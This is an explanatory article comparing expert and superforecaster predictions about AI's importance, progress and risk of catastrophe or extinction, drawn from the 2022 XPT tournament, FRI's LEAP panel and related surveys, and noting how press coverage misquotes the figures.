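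LEAP's superforecasters have also moved closer to the experts. In 2025 and again in 2026, FRI asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The superforecasters are also more hopeful, with almost 70% expecting AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

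Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. FRI asked them to forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, so about four fifths of the increase that forecasters expected by December had already happened.

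### Have newer figures replaced the old ones?

Nothing since 2022 has shown which group was closer on AI extinction. LEAP's ninth wave asked again about AI catastrophe, but the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the results includes no forecast of extinction. Superforecasters gave a figure of 0.15% in a separate survey after the XPT, but that was a quick impression rather than a worked-out forecast. The most recent considered answers from both groups to the same question about AI extinction are still the XPT's 0.38% and 3%, which predate ChatGPT.

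LEAP's figures on AI catastrophe can partly replace the XPT's, and they do so better for superforecasters than for experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title in the same IARPA tournament as the XPT's did, and others came from a public forecasting site. The experts differ more. LEAP's include leading AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, while the XPT had about 30 volunteers. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, while XPT participants had to spend several hours a week for months and defend their answers.

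LEAP's experts also answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress, so there is no single figure to compare with the XPT's 12%. One forum post about a major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey criticized an earlier LEAP question for making panelists choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no option for "none of these." A panelist who expects AI to stall before reaching even the slow scenario cannot express that view in either question.

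One result from the ninth wave fits neither side's picture of the superforecasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts said 62% and the public 35%. So the superforecasters expect serious accidents and attacks but doubt that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, which they gave a 0.88% chance by the same date.

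Other recent studies are too different from the XPT to update its 2022 figures. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe was about 8,000 times higher. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey run with FRI, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how AI progress might speed up and how that would affect society.

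Readers are most likely to confuse the XPT's figures with those in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues asked a panel about 24 kinds of risk. Even with practical safeguards, the panel put the likelihood of "catastrophic harm" above 5% for every one of them, and above 10% for several, including inequality and unemployment. The term can't mean the death of a tenth of humanity there, which is how the XPT defined a catastrophe. Someone who compared that 10% with the XPT experts' 0.35% for AI catastrophe by 2030 would wrongly conclude that worry had grown nearly thirtyfold.

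IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade publication's article on the study, cites the XPT as background and gives the chance of extinction from AI this century as "near 3 per cent." It attributes the figure to the tournament as a whole, although it was the AI experts' median and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Four years on, writers are still using the 2022 medians and quoting one without the other.

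The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1%, and the five domain experts who answered gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.09. The catastrophe forecasts will be much harder to tell apart. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2030, that will favor the superforecasters' 0.01% over the experts' 0.35% by a factor of 1.003. Even if there is none by 2100, the factor would be only about 1.11.
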